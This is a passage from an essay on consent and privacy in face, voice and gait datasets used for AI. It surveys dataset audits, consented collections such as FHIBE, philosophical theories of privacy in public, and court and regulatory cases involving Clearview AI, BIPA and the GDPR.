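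The figure of 100 million covers only the faces that the blurring missed. The curators' detector found faces in about 25% of the sample and Amazon's in about 19%, which works out to between 2.4 and 3.2 billion images in all. Users can turn off the blurring for those images. The table also lists the position of the face in each picture, which makes it easy to cut the faces out.

The auditors also found credit cards, driving licences, passports, US social security numbers and birth certificates. They give no total for identity documents, though beSpacific's *Major AI training data set contains millions of examples of personal data*, a repost of a story from *MIT Technology Review*, reports millions of them. The audit's firmest count is of résumés. The auditors searched the sample for words like "curriculum vitae", discarded fakes and illegible pages, and kept a résumé only if a public profile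 or news story matched it on at least three details. That left 168 in the sample, or an estimated 136,000 to 200,000 in the full set. Job applicants post résumés online for employers to read, but some of these résumés also gave the names and birth dates of the applicants' children, who had not written them.

People who find their own data in such a dataset may have nobody to complain to. When someone found their medical records in LAION-5B, an earlier dataset of five billion images, one of its creators said the website hosting the pictures was responsible.

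### Why ethics boards let it happen

University boards that review research on people look mainly for consent. In the United States they follow federal regulations called the Common Rule, which define a human subject as a living person with whom the researcher interacts, or about whom the researcher obtains identifiable private information. Behaviour counts as private only where someone can reasonably expect that nobody is watching or recording. Copying a public web page involves neither interaction nor private information, so the project often falls outside the rules. If the rules do apply, one exemption covers observing public behaviour, mainly where the records do not readily identify anyone, and another covers information already publicly available.

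These rules suit a psychologist who sits on a park bench and counts how many people hold a door open, because nobody could use her tallies to find the people she watched. A face or gait dataset, however, is only useful if it links several recordings of the same person. Under the Common Rule, review boards also should not count the long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained from a study among its risks, so a board that did review a face dataset would not have to ask who would use the resulting software, or on whom. Companies that take no federal money for the work generally do not have to follow the rule.

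Hong and colleagues found strangers' passports in their audit, but their university's board decided the audit was not research on human subjects because the data came from the web. The researchers still stored the images on a secure server and disguised their examples.

The boards do have some force when researchers film people themselves. In 2014 researchers at Duke University recorded students and others with eight cameras on campus, and released the footage as DukeMTMC. According to *Data and its (dis)contents* (2020), the people filmed had not consented, and researchers in the US, Europe and China received copies. In 2019, after the footage had circulated for years, one of the creators apologised for breaking the board's conditions.

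Xiang reports a *Nature* survey in which more than half of the researchers who responded did not think they needed informed consent before using images of people's faces. Some who did think consent was important said they would still use datasets collected without it, because they saw no other way to do the work.

### What happened when Microsoft withdrew its dataset

In 2019 the artist Adam Harvey and the programmer Jules LaPlace published an investigation of face datasets, and newspapers followed up. Microsoft took its MS-Celeb-1M dataset offline. It told a reporter that the research challenge was over, and did not ask anyone to stop using the data.

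*Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship* (Peng, Mathur and Narayanan, 2021) found that the original MS-Celeb-1M files were still available from two public archives after the dataset's withdrawal in 2019. Five other datasets containing its images also remained online, as did 20 repositories on the code-sharing site GitHub that offered face-recognition models already trained on it. In a sample of about a fifth of the papers that cited MS-Celeb-1M or its derivatives, researchers had used the data 54 times in 2020, which would be about 270 uses across all the papers.

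Microsoft's licence had allowed only non-commercial research. Of the 21 GitHub collections Peng and colleagues first identified, three repeated that restriction and 18 had licences allowing commercial use. A company unwilling to risk training on the pictures could download a finished model and get nearly the same result. Deleting the pictures does not change a model already trained on them.

The Duke footage also stayed in use after its removal. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan counted at least 135 later papers that used it (*Facial recognition datasets are being widely used despite being taken down*). More hopefully, researchers who searched GitHub in December 2022 found only four projects still using MS-Celeb-1M (*An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning*, 2023). But they searched for the dataset's name, and someone who uses a model trained on it need not mention that name.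 Use may well have fallen, though probably by less than that count suggests.

### Collections that asked

The most careful attempt to get consent is the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE), which Sony AI published in *Nature*. *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking* (Xiang, Andrews and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 10,318 images of 1,981 adults from 81 countries and areas. Everyone pictured signed a consent form that explained the use of biometric data. The forms were in English, so participants had to show that they could read it. Sony AI's contractors had to pay at least the local minimum wage, and the median payment to the people pictured was twelve times that. Participants can withdraw at any time and keep the money, and Sony AI promises to replace the pictures of anyone who does. Software painted over bystanders in the background, and staff checked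 every image by hand.

The researchers also published their costs, which is rare. They bought 28,703 images for about $308,500, or $10.75 each. Legal work, quality checks and a data platform cost about $450,000 more, and 25 staff worked on the project at least part-time at some point over two to three years. Each image in the final set cost about $74, not counting staff salaries.

Part of the reason is that Xiang and colleagues discarded nearly two-thirds of the images they bought. They excluded 5,855 because of problems with the consent or copyright forms, and another 3,848 because something suggested that the sender was not the person pictured. Some of these images had turned up elsewhere on the web. They suspect that decent pay attracted fraud, since contractors offered more for people who were hard to recruit, such as older people. If so, paying for consent gave some people a reason to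 sell pictures of others who had not consented.

MultiGait was far cheaper because the volunteers came to the laboratory in person. Todt and colleagues paid 15 euros for a first session of about an hour and 10 euros for each later one, about 3,900 euros in total for 199 people. They asked separately for permission to share the recordings with other researchers, and 183 people agreed. The 16 who refused could still take part and be paid, which is good evidence that they had a real choice. Few if any scraped datasets seem to have given people that choice before release.

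Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has collected speech from volunteers since 2017. Visitors to its Common Voice website record themselves reading sentences aloud, and other visitors check the recordings. By 2024 the collection held more than 30,000 hours in over 120 languages. Mozilla does not pay the volunteers. It releases the recordings into the public domain, so a volunteer who later regrets taking part cannot recall copies that others have downloaded.

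| Collection | Did the collectors ask? | People | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| FERET (1996) | Yes | 1,199 | 14,126 images |
| MS-Celeb-1M (2016) | No | nearly 100,000 | 10 million images |
| VoxCeleb, second version (2018) | No | about 6,000 | over 1 million clips |
| GREW (2021) | Signs only | 26,345 | 128,671 walks |
| CommonPool (2023) | No | unknown | 12.8 billion images |
| FHIBE (2025) | Yes, paid | 1,981 | 10,318 images |
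| MultiGait (2026) | Yes, paid | 199 | about 35,000 walks |

A dataset the size of FHIBE is big enough to test a face recognition program for some purposes. Its 1,981 people form about two million pairs. A program with a false match rate of one in a million would wrongly match about two of those pairs, and one ten times worse would wrongly match about twenty, so a tester could tell them apart. The dataset is too small to check a claim of one in a billion, the sort of rate needed to search a national database. Small groups are also hard to test. When Xiang and colleagues divided the images by age, pronoun, ancestry and skin tone together, the median group had nine images.

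Training a system takes much more data than testing one. Apple said it had used over a billion images to train the face unlock on its phones, which would cost almost $11 billion at $10.75 each. Ten million images, the size of MS-Celeb-1M, would cost about $108 million, which a large technology company could afford but a university department could not. For voice, volunteers have come closer to supplying enough data. OpenAI trained its Whisper transcription program on 680,000 hours of audio from the web, roughly twenty times what Common Voice had gathered from volunteers, and developers do use Common Voice for training as well as testing.

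Consented pictures differ from scraped ones in composition as well as price. People photographed for a study tend to stand in the middle of the frame, facing the camera, and many programs did better on FHIBE than on scraped images. So a program that does well on consented pictures may still fail on people in the street.

### Being seen and being mis-seen

In 2019 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a set of about a million Flickr photos chosen to cover a wider range of people than earlier sets. Reviewers praised it until journalists pointed out that the pictures came from Flickr. People who found their photos in the set sued Microsoft, Amazon and Google, which had used it to make their software fairer.

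Xiang uses cases like this to argue that people have two interests, and that strict consent rules protect the first but do some harm to the second. People want to be "unseen" by AI, meaning that companies don't have their pictures. They also don't want to be "mis-seen", which happens when a program works badly on people like them because it learned from too few of them. Strict rules make large and varied datasets expensive, favour companies like Facebook whose users upload billions of pictures for free, and leave everyone else with staged photos, often from a single country. Companies' lawyers also tend to block the collection of data on race, which is needed to check whether a program treats races equally.

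People can be scanned even if their photos are not in the training data. In 2019 police arrested Nijeer Parks, a Black man, because of a false face match. He spent ten days in jail and paid nearly $5,000 for his defence before the case was dismissed.

The argument is weakest for arrests, as Xiang more or less accepts, because a legislature can ban police use of face recognition. A group that the police already watch closely may not want to be easier to identify. The argument is much stronger for software that detects pedestrians for a self-driving car, because nobody benefits from the car failing to detect them.

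Scraping has not produced balanced datasets. Xiang and colleagues cite estimates that only 1.7% to 3% of the images in three widely used non-consensual datasets came from Africa. In FHIBE the figure is 44.7%, because Sony AI's contractors recruited and paid people there. Scraping mostly collects images of the people who already appear most online. Some collectors who scraped more images to correct imbalances treated the people they added worse. The makers of one dataset searched Google Images for words such as "baby" and "teenager" to fill a gap in the ages, and Raji and Fried note that such collections rarely involve even the parents' consent.

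Better testing may also reduce the need for pictures. Three face-verification programs were less accurate for women than for men on FHIBE, and Xiang and colleagues traced this to women's hairstyles varying more from picture to picture. They suggest making the software less sensitive to hair, which a developer might manage without collecting many more photos of women.

The conflict is less sharp than it looked in 2022, and Xiang, who led the work on FHIBE, did much to reduce it, but it remains. Programs that outline the parts of a face did worse on older people, largely because they handled grey and white beards badly. Fixing that will probably require more pictures of old men, who belong to one of the groups that Sony AI's contractors found hardest to recruit, even at a higher price.

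## Does showing your face or voice in public count as permission?

Collectors who did not ask for consent often say that the material was already public. They may mean that people consent to being recorded by going out, which makes those people much like Hume's man who was carried aboard a ship asleep and is said to accept the captain's authority because he stays on board. Or they may mean that nobody needs a person's consent, because she has no claim against others seeing her face and so has nothing to waive. The second argument is much stronger, and the US Supreme Court has supported it for fifty years.

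### Nothing to waive

In the early 1970s a Chicago grand jury investigating illegal gambling had recordings of intercepted conversations and wanted to identify the speakers, so it ordered about twenty people to read a transcript into a recorder. Antonio Dionisio refused, arguing in part that this would be an unreasonable search under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution. The Supreme Court ruled against him in *United States v. Dionisio* (1973). Justice Potter Stewart wrote that a voice, like a face or handwriting, is constantly exposed to the public, and that nobody can reasonably expect "that his face will be a mystery to the world". In a companion case the Court applied the same reasoning to handwriting, meaning the shape of the letters, not the choice of words.

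Philosophers have made a moral version of the argument. In *Privacy, Morality, and the Law* (1983), William Parent defined privacy as the condition of other people not having undocumented personal knowledge about you. Facts in newspapers and court files are documented, so by his definition, learning them invades nobody's privacy. In his example, someone leafing through old newspapers finds a story about a child prodigy who became a gambler and an alcoholic, and it's hard to see what the reader did wrong.

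Judith Jarvis Thomson's *The Right to Privacy* (1975) reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. She thought the right to privacy consists only of other rights, mostly over one's body and property. A couple who shout at each other beside open windows can't complain that people in the street hear them, but if they quarrel quietly behind closed windows, a neighbour who listens with an amplifier wrongs them.

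Requiring consent for looking would also be very odd. Suppose a neighbour notices that Helen leaves for the bus at half past seven. He doesn't wrong her by noticing or remembering it, and probably not by writing it in his diary. If he needed her permission, so would novelists, journalists and anyone who tells a story about something they saw on a train. In 2006 a New York judge dismissed a suit by Erno Nussenzweig, an Orthodox Jewish man whom the photographer Philip-Lorca diCorcia had photographed without his knowledge in Times Square. Nussenzweig objected on religious grounds to the exhibition and sale of his picture. The judge ruled that the picture was art and so was not restricted by New York's law on the commercial use of people's likenesses.

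The legal scholar William Simon, writing in *Boston Review*, adds that privacy advocates overlook what people gain from being seen. "Eyes on the street" can reassure people, and a life of complete control over one's personal information might be lonely. He also thinks it is inconsistent to want the state to regulate business and run welfare programmes while assuming the worst about how it would use information.

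### A face without a name

Justice Stewart wrote in *United States v. Dionisio* that no one can reasonably expect his face to be a mystery to the world. He was right about faces, but someone who sees a woman at the bus stop every morning can know her face without knowing her name. Pomona College's class notes on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum call this privacy by anonymity, meaning that a person can be out in public while who she is and where she is going stay effectively private. Anyone who follows her or hides a tracking device on her takes that privacy away. The Court in *Dionisio* did not have to consider what happens when a machine can put a name to any voice in the country, because the grand jury already had the names of the twenty or so people whose voices it wanted to record.

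Nissenbaum (1998) called this "the problem of privacy in public" in *Protecting Privacy in an Information Age*, and thought most earlier theories had missed it because they protected only private places and intimate facts. She cites a 1985 article in which the computer scientist Larry Hunter predicted that the coming revolution would lie in analysing information people already share, not in gathering more of it. One of her cases is from 1990, when the software company Lotus and the credit bureau Equifax announced a set of compact discs listing the names, addresses, estimated incomes and buying habits of about 120 million Americans. The companies said, more or less truthfully, that others could already get this information. Some 30,000 people complained, and the companies cancelled the product.

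Her own theory, contextual integrity, starts from the observation that people share information in settings, and each setting has norms about who may pass what to whom. Patients tell doctors things that they would not tell employers, and doctors may pass them to a specialist but not to the patient's boss. In its later form the theory describes any flow of information by five features:

- the person it is about
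- the sender
- the recipient
- the kind of information
- the terms on which it moves, such as in confidence, for a fee or because a court demanded it

If a new practice changes any of these five factors in a way that breaks the norms of the original setting, it violates privacy unless somebody can justify it. Whether the information was "public" is not one of the factors.

The class photo passes through several hands:

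| Sender | Recipient | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| The school | Families and staff | A keepsake of the year |
| A pupil's father | Anyone who visits his page | Showing off his son |
| The website hosting his page | A company that scrapes it | None |
| That company | A customer with a picture of Helen | Matching photos and links, for a fee |

The father has stretched the school's norms a little, though many parents do the same and few teachers would object. The scraping company breaks them outright. It has no connection with the school, and it turns a picture of a class into twenty-nine templates, a different kind of information. The customer may be someone Helen would have avoided at the school gate. The photo never contained any secret of hers, so under Parent's definition she loses no privacy at any step, which counts against the definition.

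Critics say the theory is conservative, since almost any new technology breaks some old norm. Simon complains of a "sentimental disposition toward past convention" that hides what new technologies could contribute to order and justice. The opposite worry seems more serious. If norms are only what people are used to, a company can manufacture permission by continuing a practice until it no longer surprises anyone.

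Nissenbaum replies that existing norms get only the benefit of the doubt. A new practice can replace them if it serves the purposes of the setting better, but people being used to the practice doesn't show that it does. This test works well for schools and hospitals, which have fairly clear purposes. It works less well for a pavement, which people use for shopping, protest, exercise and many other things, so it is hard to say what purpose the doorbell cameras on Helen's street ought to serve.

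### Facts nobody disclosed

Even people who accept that Helen has waived any claim over her face might doubt that she has waived one over everything software can infer from it. In *Privacy Rights and Public Information* (2019), Benedict Rumbold and James Wilson argue that a person who makes one fact public does not automatically give up her right over further facts that others can infer from it, so someone can violate her privacy using only public material. They think the matter is more complicated than the view that people have no right to privacy over information that was never private and give up the right over anything they make public.

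Consent to one act does not cover the next, so when Helen mentioned her subject, her exam board and her bus journey, she did not agree to reveal who oxbow_lake is. Canada's Supreme Court made a similar point in a 2024 case about internet addresses, in which Justice Karakatsanis wrote that companies build profiles "filled with information the users never knew they were revealing". *Clearview AI Inc. v. British Columbia (Information and Privacy Commissioner)* (Iyer, 2026) quotes the case at length.

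One problem for Rumbold and Wilson's view is that people draw inferences all the time, often without trying. A colleague sees that Helen has stopped wearing her ring and concludes that her marriage has ended. If she has a right that he not infer this, then he has violated it just by thinking, and a right to control what other people think looks much worse than the problem it solves. The view is easier to defend as a limit on deliberate effort. The colleague couldn't help noticing, whereas a company that runs millions of strangers' posts through a language model to find out who wrote them is trying to learn what they withheld, and could choose not to. But this narrows the right a good deal, and it leaves a curious colleague who looks hard for clues as a borderline case.

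### Can harmless acts add up to a wrong?

Nissenbaum rejected the assumption that putting facts together cannot violate privacy if each fact alone does not. Arithmetic supports her. Suppose a country has 200,000 secondary teachers, of whom one in ten teaches geography, one in four uses Helen's exam board and one in 500 has a bus journey like hers. Any one of these facts fits hundreds or thousands of people. If they are independent, the number who fit all three is

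200,000 × 1/10 × 1/4 × 1/500 = 10.

One more detail could easily identify her. None of the posts identified her, so the collection contains more than what was already public.

In the 1990s, the philosopher Jeffrey Reiman argued that people have privacy partly because their movements and other public activities are scattered over space and time, and nobody puts them together. The US Supreme Court had already applied a similar idea to paper records in 1989, when it let the FBI withhold a man's criminal record from journalists. The entries came from public files, but the Court reasoned that a summary in one place is very different from records that someone must hunt for in courthouses around the country. The phrase "practical obscurity" comes from that case.

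The standard objection is that many permissible acts cannot add up to a wrong. If one photo of Helen at the bus stop is harmless, so is the second, and nobody can say which photo turns harmless collecting into surveillance. Similarly, a doorman who has worked in one building for forty years has wronged no one by learning when every resident comes home.

The first step of the objection is false as a general rule, because whether an act is permissible can depend on what else the person has done. Anyone may walk behind a stranger for a minute, but not every day for a month. The lack of a sharp line doesn't save the objection, since enough cars will make a quiet road noisy even though nobody can say exactly how many it takes. Following a stranger is wrong partly because it frightens her, but most people would object even if she never found out.

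The more useful reply is to ask whether a plan as a whole is permissible. A company that sets out to copy every face on the web has one project, even if it takes billions of small acts to carry out. The same is true of a man who tunnels into a bank by removing spoonfuls of earth. The doorman had no such project, and neither do Helen's neighbours, who each wanted to know who was at the door. The company that stores their videos would have one if it made all of them searchable by face.

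Aggregation can have depth, meaning many facts about one person, such as all of Helen's journeys for a year, or breadth, meaning one or two facts about nearly everybody, which is what a face search engine needs. Most versions of the aggregation argument rely on depth, but a single named photo of Helen is enough to identify her in any crowd if the same database covers the rest of the crowd. Neither is a strong objection to training a model, because each additional person usually makes any one person's contribution matter less.

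### Location data and the Supreme Court

The depth of the data was the first consideration to persuade the Supreme Court, in *Carpenter v. United States* (2018). The FBI had obtained 127 days of records showing which phone masts a robbery suspect's phone had connected to, an average of 101 locations a day. Under the third-party doctrine, which dates from the 1970s, people lose Fourth Amendment protection for information they hand to a company. The Court refused to apply the doctrine. It held that people have a reasonable expectation of privacy in the whole of their movements, including those along public streets, and that phone location is "not truly 'shared'" in the normal sense, because taking part in modern society requires a phone. It limited the holding to seven days or more of records and said it was not casting doubt on ordinary tools such as security cameras.

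The U.S. Supreme Court's *Chatrie v. United States* (2026) went further. In May 2019 a man robbed a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and the police could not identify him. They obtained a geofence warrant, which ordered Google to produce location data for every phone within 150 metres of the building from half an hour before the robbery to half an hour after. The data were anonymous at first. The police narrowed the list twice, and Google then named three users, including Okello Chatrie. The data came from Location History, a service that recorded a phone's position about every two minutes, to within around twenty metres.

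The government argued that an hour or two of data was too little to count as a search, which resembles the case for treating exposure as permission. The Court replied that Fourth Amendment protection doesn't start only once an intrusion goes too far, especially when officers can pick any portion they like from a database that covers everybody. Under this reasoning, no one has to identify the photo at which collecting becomes surveillance, because what matters is the database officers can search, not how much they take from it.

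The government also pointed out that Chatrie had chosen to turn Location History on. This did not persuade the Court, because Google repeatedly prompted people to turn it on and often warned that their devices would not "work correctly" otherwise. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a 6–3 majority, said that people do not share private information with third parties "just by doing the ordinary things cellphone users do" (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). Justice Samuel Alito wrote in dissent that Chatrie had no expectation of privacy. Police now generally need a warrant for such data, according to Bomboy (2026), in *Justices say police access to geofence data falls under Fourth Amendment protection*.

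Showing your face in public is at least as ordinary as carrying a phone, and harder to avoid. Still, neither decision overruled *Dionisio*, and a court could treat faces differently from phone location records. Google held Chatrie's location on his behalf, almost like a personal journal, whereas anyone at the bus stop can see Helen's face. If police searched a whole city's camera footage for her face, that would closely resemble what the Court restricted in *Chatrie*. Comparing one photo of a robber with pictures that people had posted themselves is less similar. The Fourth Amendment restrains only the government, so neither case prevents a private company from building the database.

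### The free expression objection

Canada has a privacy law that does apply to companies, and regulators there have tested it on Clearview AI. This American firm copies faces from public websites, converts them into templates and sells searches, mainly to police forces. By 2023 it had 30 billion images. In 2021 privacy commissioners found that it had broken Canadian law by not getting consent, and the commissioners of Alberta, British Columbia and Quebec ordered it to stop collecting people's faces in their provinces. Clearview challenged the orders in court. It has also faced fines and lawsuits in other countries.

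Alberta and British Columbia both have an exception for publicly available information, but their regulations define it through examples such as magazines, books and newspapers, and the commissioners held that social media pages did not qualify. Clearview argued in Alberta that this violated its freedom of expression. In 2025 Justice Feasby of the Court of King's Bench largely agreed (quoted in Sookman, 2025). He reasoned that because Canada's constitution protects owning expressive material, it may also protect gathering that material with a bot when the gathering is part of a process that conveys meaning. The province therefore had to show that its consent rule restricted expression no more than necessary.

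The rule failed because, under the commissioner's reading, an ordinary search engine such as Google, which also copies people's pictures without asking them, would need consent from every person in its index. The commissioner pointed out that website owners can opt out of Google's index but not Clearview's. The judge accepted this difference but said it did not matter, because the rule depended on where information came from and not on how it was used. He deleted the examples from the rule, which left "publication" to mean something intentionally made public. The exception now covers anything people post without privacy settings.

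Clearview still lost because Alberta's law also requires a reasonable purpose for using personal information, with or without consent, and the judge agreed with the commissioner that Clearview had none. The law firm Blakes therefore warned clients that the ruling did not let them use social media posts indiscriminately. Sookman reads the ruling as a strong hint that companies may train AI on public posts if the purpose is reasonable. On 4 December 2026 the Alberta Court of Appeal upheld the findings that the province's law applied to Clearview and that the company had no reasonable purpose (Mach, 2026, *Alberta Court of Appeal rules Clearview AI breached privacy law*), and this loss does not depend on how broadly anyone defines a publication.

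The British Columbia Court of Appeal dismissed Clearview's appeal in February 2026. The court did not have to rule on free expression, because Clearview's only constitutional argument in that appeal was that a province cannot regulate an American company with no business there. The court found the commissioner's narrow reading of the exception reasonable, without deciding whether it was the best one. So in British Columbia a company needs consent for a face on a public social media page, while in Alberta, on Justice Feasby's reading, it may not need it. Clearview asked the Supreme Court of Canada for permission to appeal in April 2026, and the parties had filed their arguments by early June, according to the court's docket for *Clearview AI Inc. v. Information and Privacy Commissioner for British Columbia* (2026).

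Justice Feasby's objection is a good argument against requiring consent for every copy of every public page, since most people are glad that search engines exist. It is much weaker support for the claim that exposure is permission. He reasoned that someone who posts a picture without privacy settings expects search engines to index it, and may even want them to. This reasoning relies on what people expect in a particular setting, which is close to Nissenbaum's method. It doesn't support Clearview, because few people who post holiday pictures expect a police search engine to measure their faces.

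It also assumes that the person in the picture is the one who posted it. A pupil's father intentionally made Helen's class photo public, so it may well count as a publication in Alberta, but nobody asked her. The political scientist Mark Tunick argues that people can have a legitimate interest in how far information about them spreads, even when others are free to speak about it.

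## What do consent laws demand, and what happened when they met scraping?

Clearview lost in Alberta because it had no reasonable purpose, which the law there requires even when people have consented. Illinois relies much more on consent. Under its Biometric Information Privacy Act (BIPA) of 2008, a company needs a person's written consent before it takes their faceprint or voiceprint. The GDPR accepts consent as one of several grounds for collecting them. Both laws were easiest to apply to companies that already had an account or a contract with the people concerned, and scrapers have neither.

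### A written yes in Illinois

Pay By Touch, which let shoppers pay with a fingerprint, went bankrupt shortly before Illinois legislators wrote BIPA, and its customers did not know who would end up with their prints. The Act covers fingerprints, voiceprints and scans of the eye, hand or face. Before collecting any of these, a company must tell the person in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get her written release. The Illinois General Assembly's *740 ILCS 14/15* also requires the company to publish a schedule for destroying the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last dealings with the company, whichever comes first.

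A written release can fall short of valid consent. Illinois's Biometric Information Privacy Act counts a release that an employee signs as a condition of employment, so a signature satisfies the law even if the employee had to scan their fingers or leave the job. The Act also exempts state and local agencies, so the Chicago police do not need a release.

The Act covers only two of the four signals that people expose every day. Its list leaves out gait, and it expressly excludes writing samples. It also excludes photographs, so a company may keep Helen's picture without asking and needs her release only when it scans the geometry of her face.

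Companies took notice of the law because anyone whose rights they violate can sue and recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or $5,000 for an intentional or reckless one. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court ruled that a mother could sue the Six Flags amusement parks for taking her fourteen-year-old son's thumbprint, even if he had suffered no further harm. In 2023 the same court held that every scan was a separate violation. The defendant in that case, White Castle, a hamburger chain whose staff scanned their fingers to use its computers, estimated that it could owe more than $17 billion. Under that rule, a worker who scanned a finger four times a day for 250 days could in theory have claimed $1,000,000 for a year's work, at $1,000 per scan.

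Legislators changed the rule in August 2024. Repeated scans of one person by the same method now count as a single violation, so the same worker can claim $1,000. On 1 April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the change to cases already under way, as Canter explains in *Seventh Circuit Holds That BIPA Amendment Applies Retroactively*. The amendment seems sensible to me in the worker's case, but a company that scans millions of people once each gains nothing from it.

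### Does the template identify anyone?

Clayton Zellmer never used Facebook, but his friends posted photos of him there, much as the pupil's father did with Helen. Facebook's Tag Suggestions feature turned each face in such photos into a string of numbers, which Facebook called a face signature. It compared the signature with stored templates of the uploader's friends who had switched on face recognition, then deleted the signature.

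Zellmer sued because Facebook had never asked for his consent. The trial judge ruled against him, finding it unreasonable to make a company get consent from "total strangers". On appeal, Judge Ryan Nelson (2024), in *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, rejected that reasoning. He held that because the Act protects "a person's or a customer's" data, it must protect people who are not customers, however inconvenient that is for the company. Zellmer still lost, because Nelson also held that a biometric identifier must be able to identify someone and that, on the evidence, a face signature could not.

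The ruling fits Zellmer's own situation better than it fits face signatures in general. The same kind of signature led Facebook to a name when it came from a friend with a stored template. Zellmer stayed anonymous because Facebook had no named template of him and kept the signature for a fraction of a second. Whether a template can identify someone therefore depends on what else its holder has. Clearview's templates would easily count as identifying, because it stores them alongside links to the pages where it found the faces. The question is harder for a program trained on a million voices.

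### The European ban and its exceptions

The GDPR prohibits processing biometric data to identify a person uniquely, with exceptions such as explicit consent. Its definition of biometric data covers behavioural as well as physical traits, so it includes a gait template and arguably a profile of someone's writing habits. A photo becomes biometric data only when someone processes it with software that can recognise the person.

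One exception covers data that the person herself has "manifestly made public", and scrapers would like to apply it to every face on the open web. But the father's post does not meet this test, because Helen did not make the data public herself. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023, in a case against Meta, that people must have chosen, with full knowledge, to make the data accessible to an unlimited number of others. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, went further in its 2023 guidelines on police face recognition. It wrote that someone who publishes a photo has not also published the template that software can compute from it. Rumbold and Wilson make the same point about inferred facts.

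A company needs only a legal basis to process personal data outside the ban, and it can often use its legitimate interests instead of consent. The interest must be lawful, the processing must be necessary for it, and the interests and rights of the people concerned must not outweigh it. The company doesn't have to ask people first, though they can object afterwards. Most AI training relies on this basis, since a company that trains a speech generator, for example, can say that it isn't trying to identify anyone.

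| | BIPA | GDPR |
|---|---|---|
| Signals covered | Face and voice, plus fingerprints, hands and eyes | Any physical or behavioural trait used to identify someone |
| Consent | Written release | Explicit consent, or another exception |
| Usual enforcer | The person affected, in court | A national regulator |
| Penalty | $1,000 or $5,000 per violation | Up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

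### Clearview in Europe

Clearview became widely known in January 2020, when Kashmir Hill reported in *The New York Times* that more than 600 police forces had started using it in the past year. The company had copied about three billion pictures from Facebook, YouTube, the payment app Venmo and millions of other sites.

European regulators found the legal case against Clearview easy to decide. The French regulator reasoned that people who post a photo may expect others to look at it, but not to feed it to a face-recognition system for the police. It rejected Clearview's claim to a legitimate interest, as did the other regulators.

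| Country | Year | Fine |
|---|---|---|
| Italy | 2022 | €20 million |
| Greece | 2022 | €20 million |
| France | 2022 | €20 million, plus €5.2 million in 2023 for not complying |
| Netherlands | 2024 | €30.5 million |
| United Kingdom | 2022 | £7.5 million |

Clearview's fines from the four EU countries total €95.7 million. The company has no office in the EU and says it has no customers there and the GDPR does not apply to it. A regulator can seize a local company's bank account, but American courts generally do not collect other countries' fines. The Dutch regulator therefore said it would look into holding Clearview's directors personally liable. In October 2025 the Austrian privacy group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers, who could face arrest if they travelled to Europe. According to noyb, Clearview had contested only the British fine.

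Regulators have had more success with Clearview's customers, which, unlike the company, have local offices. In 2021 the Swedish regulator fined the country's police 2.5 million kronor for using Clearview. Such fines can keep European police from using the product, but they don't remove Europeans from its database.

The British case was about whether UK law applied to Clearview. The UK's version of the GDPR applies to a foreign company if its processing relates to monitoring the behaviour of people in the UK. In 2023 a tribunal cancelled the fine because Clearview's customers were foreign police and security agencies, whose work the tribunal considered outside the law's scope. The Upper Tribunal reversed this in October 2025. It held that a private company does not gain a foreign state's immunity by selling to it, and that collecting and sorting people's pictures by machine can count as monitoring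 even if no person is watching. It sent the case back to the lower tribunal to decide Clearview's appeal on its merits. The ruling widened the regulator's legal reach, but even if the fine is upheld, it would be hard to collect from Clearview in New York.

### Clearview in America

American plaintiffs could sue Clearview in their own country. In May 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and several groups, including one for survivors of sexual violence, sued the company in an Illinois state court under BIPA. Clearview argued that the US Constitution's protection of free speech covered its work, but the judge refused to dismiss the case. In the 2022 settlement, Clearview paid no damages to the people in its database, but it agreed to stop selling access to the database to most private companies nationwide, and to stop serving Illinois police for five years.

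Other plaintiffs sued Clearview for damages, and their suits were consolidated in a federal court in Chicago. The company could not afford a large payment, so the two sides agreed to a new kind of settlement that would give class members a stake of about 23% in Clearview. They would be paid if the company listed its shares or went into liquidation. According to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Privacy Equity Deal Could Collapse on Process Issue* (2026), a court-appointed official could also sell the stake or demand cash. A federal judge approved the deal in March 2025, when Clearview's database held more than 60 billion images, the National Law Review reported.

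The stake was worth about $52 million at the $225 million valuation used in the negotiations. If one American in ten had claimed an equal share, each would have received roughly $1.50 before lawyers' fees. Clearview did not have to delete anyone's picture or stop using it. Public Citizen, a consumer group that represented two objectors, complained that the deal effectively made class members endorse the activity they had sued over. A bipartisan group of states supported the objectors. According to Bloomberg Law's *Clearview AI Biometric Deal Faces Renewed Pushback From States* (2025), the states argued that without an order against Clearview, the deal should at least have let everyone opt out.

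The objectors had a good point about incentives, because the class members' stake in Clearview would be worth more if the company sold more searches of their faces. The deal also treated silence as permission, since members who do not opt out of a class action of this kind lose the right to sue over the same claims. Most people in Clearview's database do not know they are in it, so few could meet Simmons's first condition, which is knowing that the situation calls for an answer.

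On 13 July 2026 an appeals court threw out the approval, but for a narrower reason. Judge David Hamilton (2026) found nothing inherently wrong with paying people in equity or with letting Clearview carry on. The problem was that the deal gave some class members far more money than others, while the nationwide class and the state subclasses had no separate representatives to negotiate for them, as Maatman, Ryan and Zmick (2026) explain in *Seventh Circuit Undoes Novel Privacy Class Settlement*. The case went back to the trial court, where a new deal negotiated by separate representatives could still offer shares without requiring deletion.

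### Nine suits over voices

In May 2026 seven Illinois journalists, podcasters and audiobook narrators sued nine technology companies in Chicago's federal court. Biometric Update's *Tech giants sued under BIPA over voiceprints used to train AI* lists the defendants as Google, Amazon, Apple, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia, ElevenLabs, Adobe and Samsung. The plaintiffs include Carol Marin, a broadcast journalist for five decades, and Lindsey Dorcus, who has narrated more than 200 audiobooks. The plaintiffs say the companies took voiceprints from their recordings, without notice or a written release, to build speech software that now competes with them for work.

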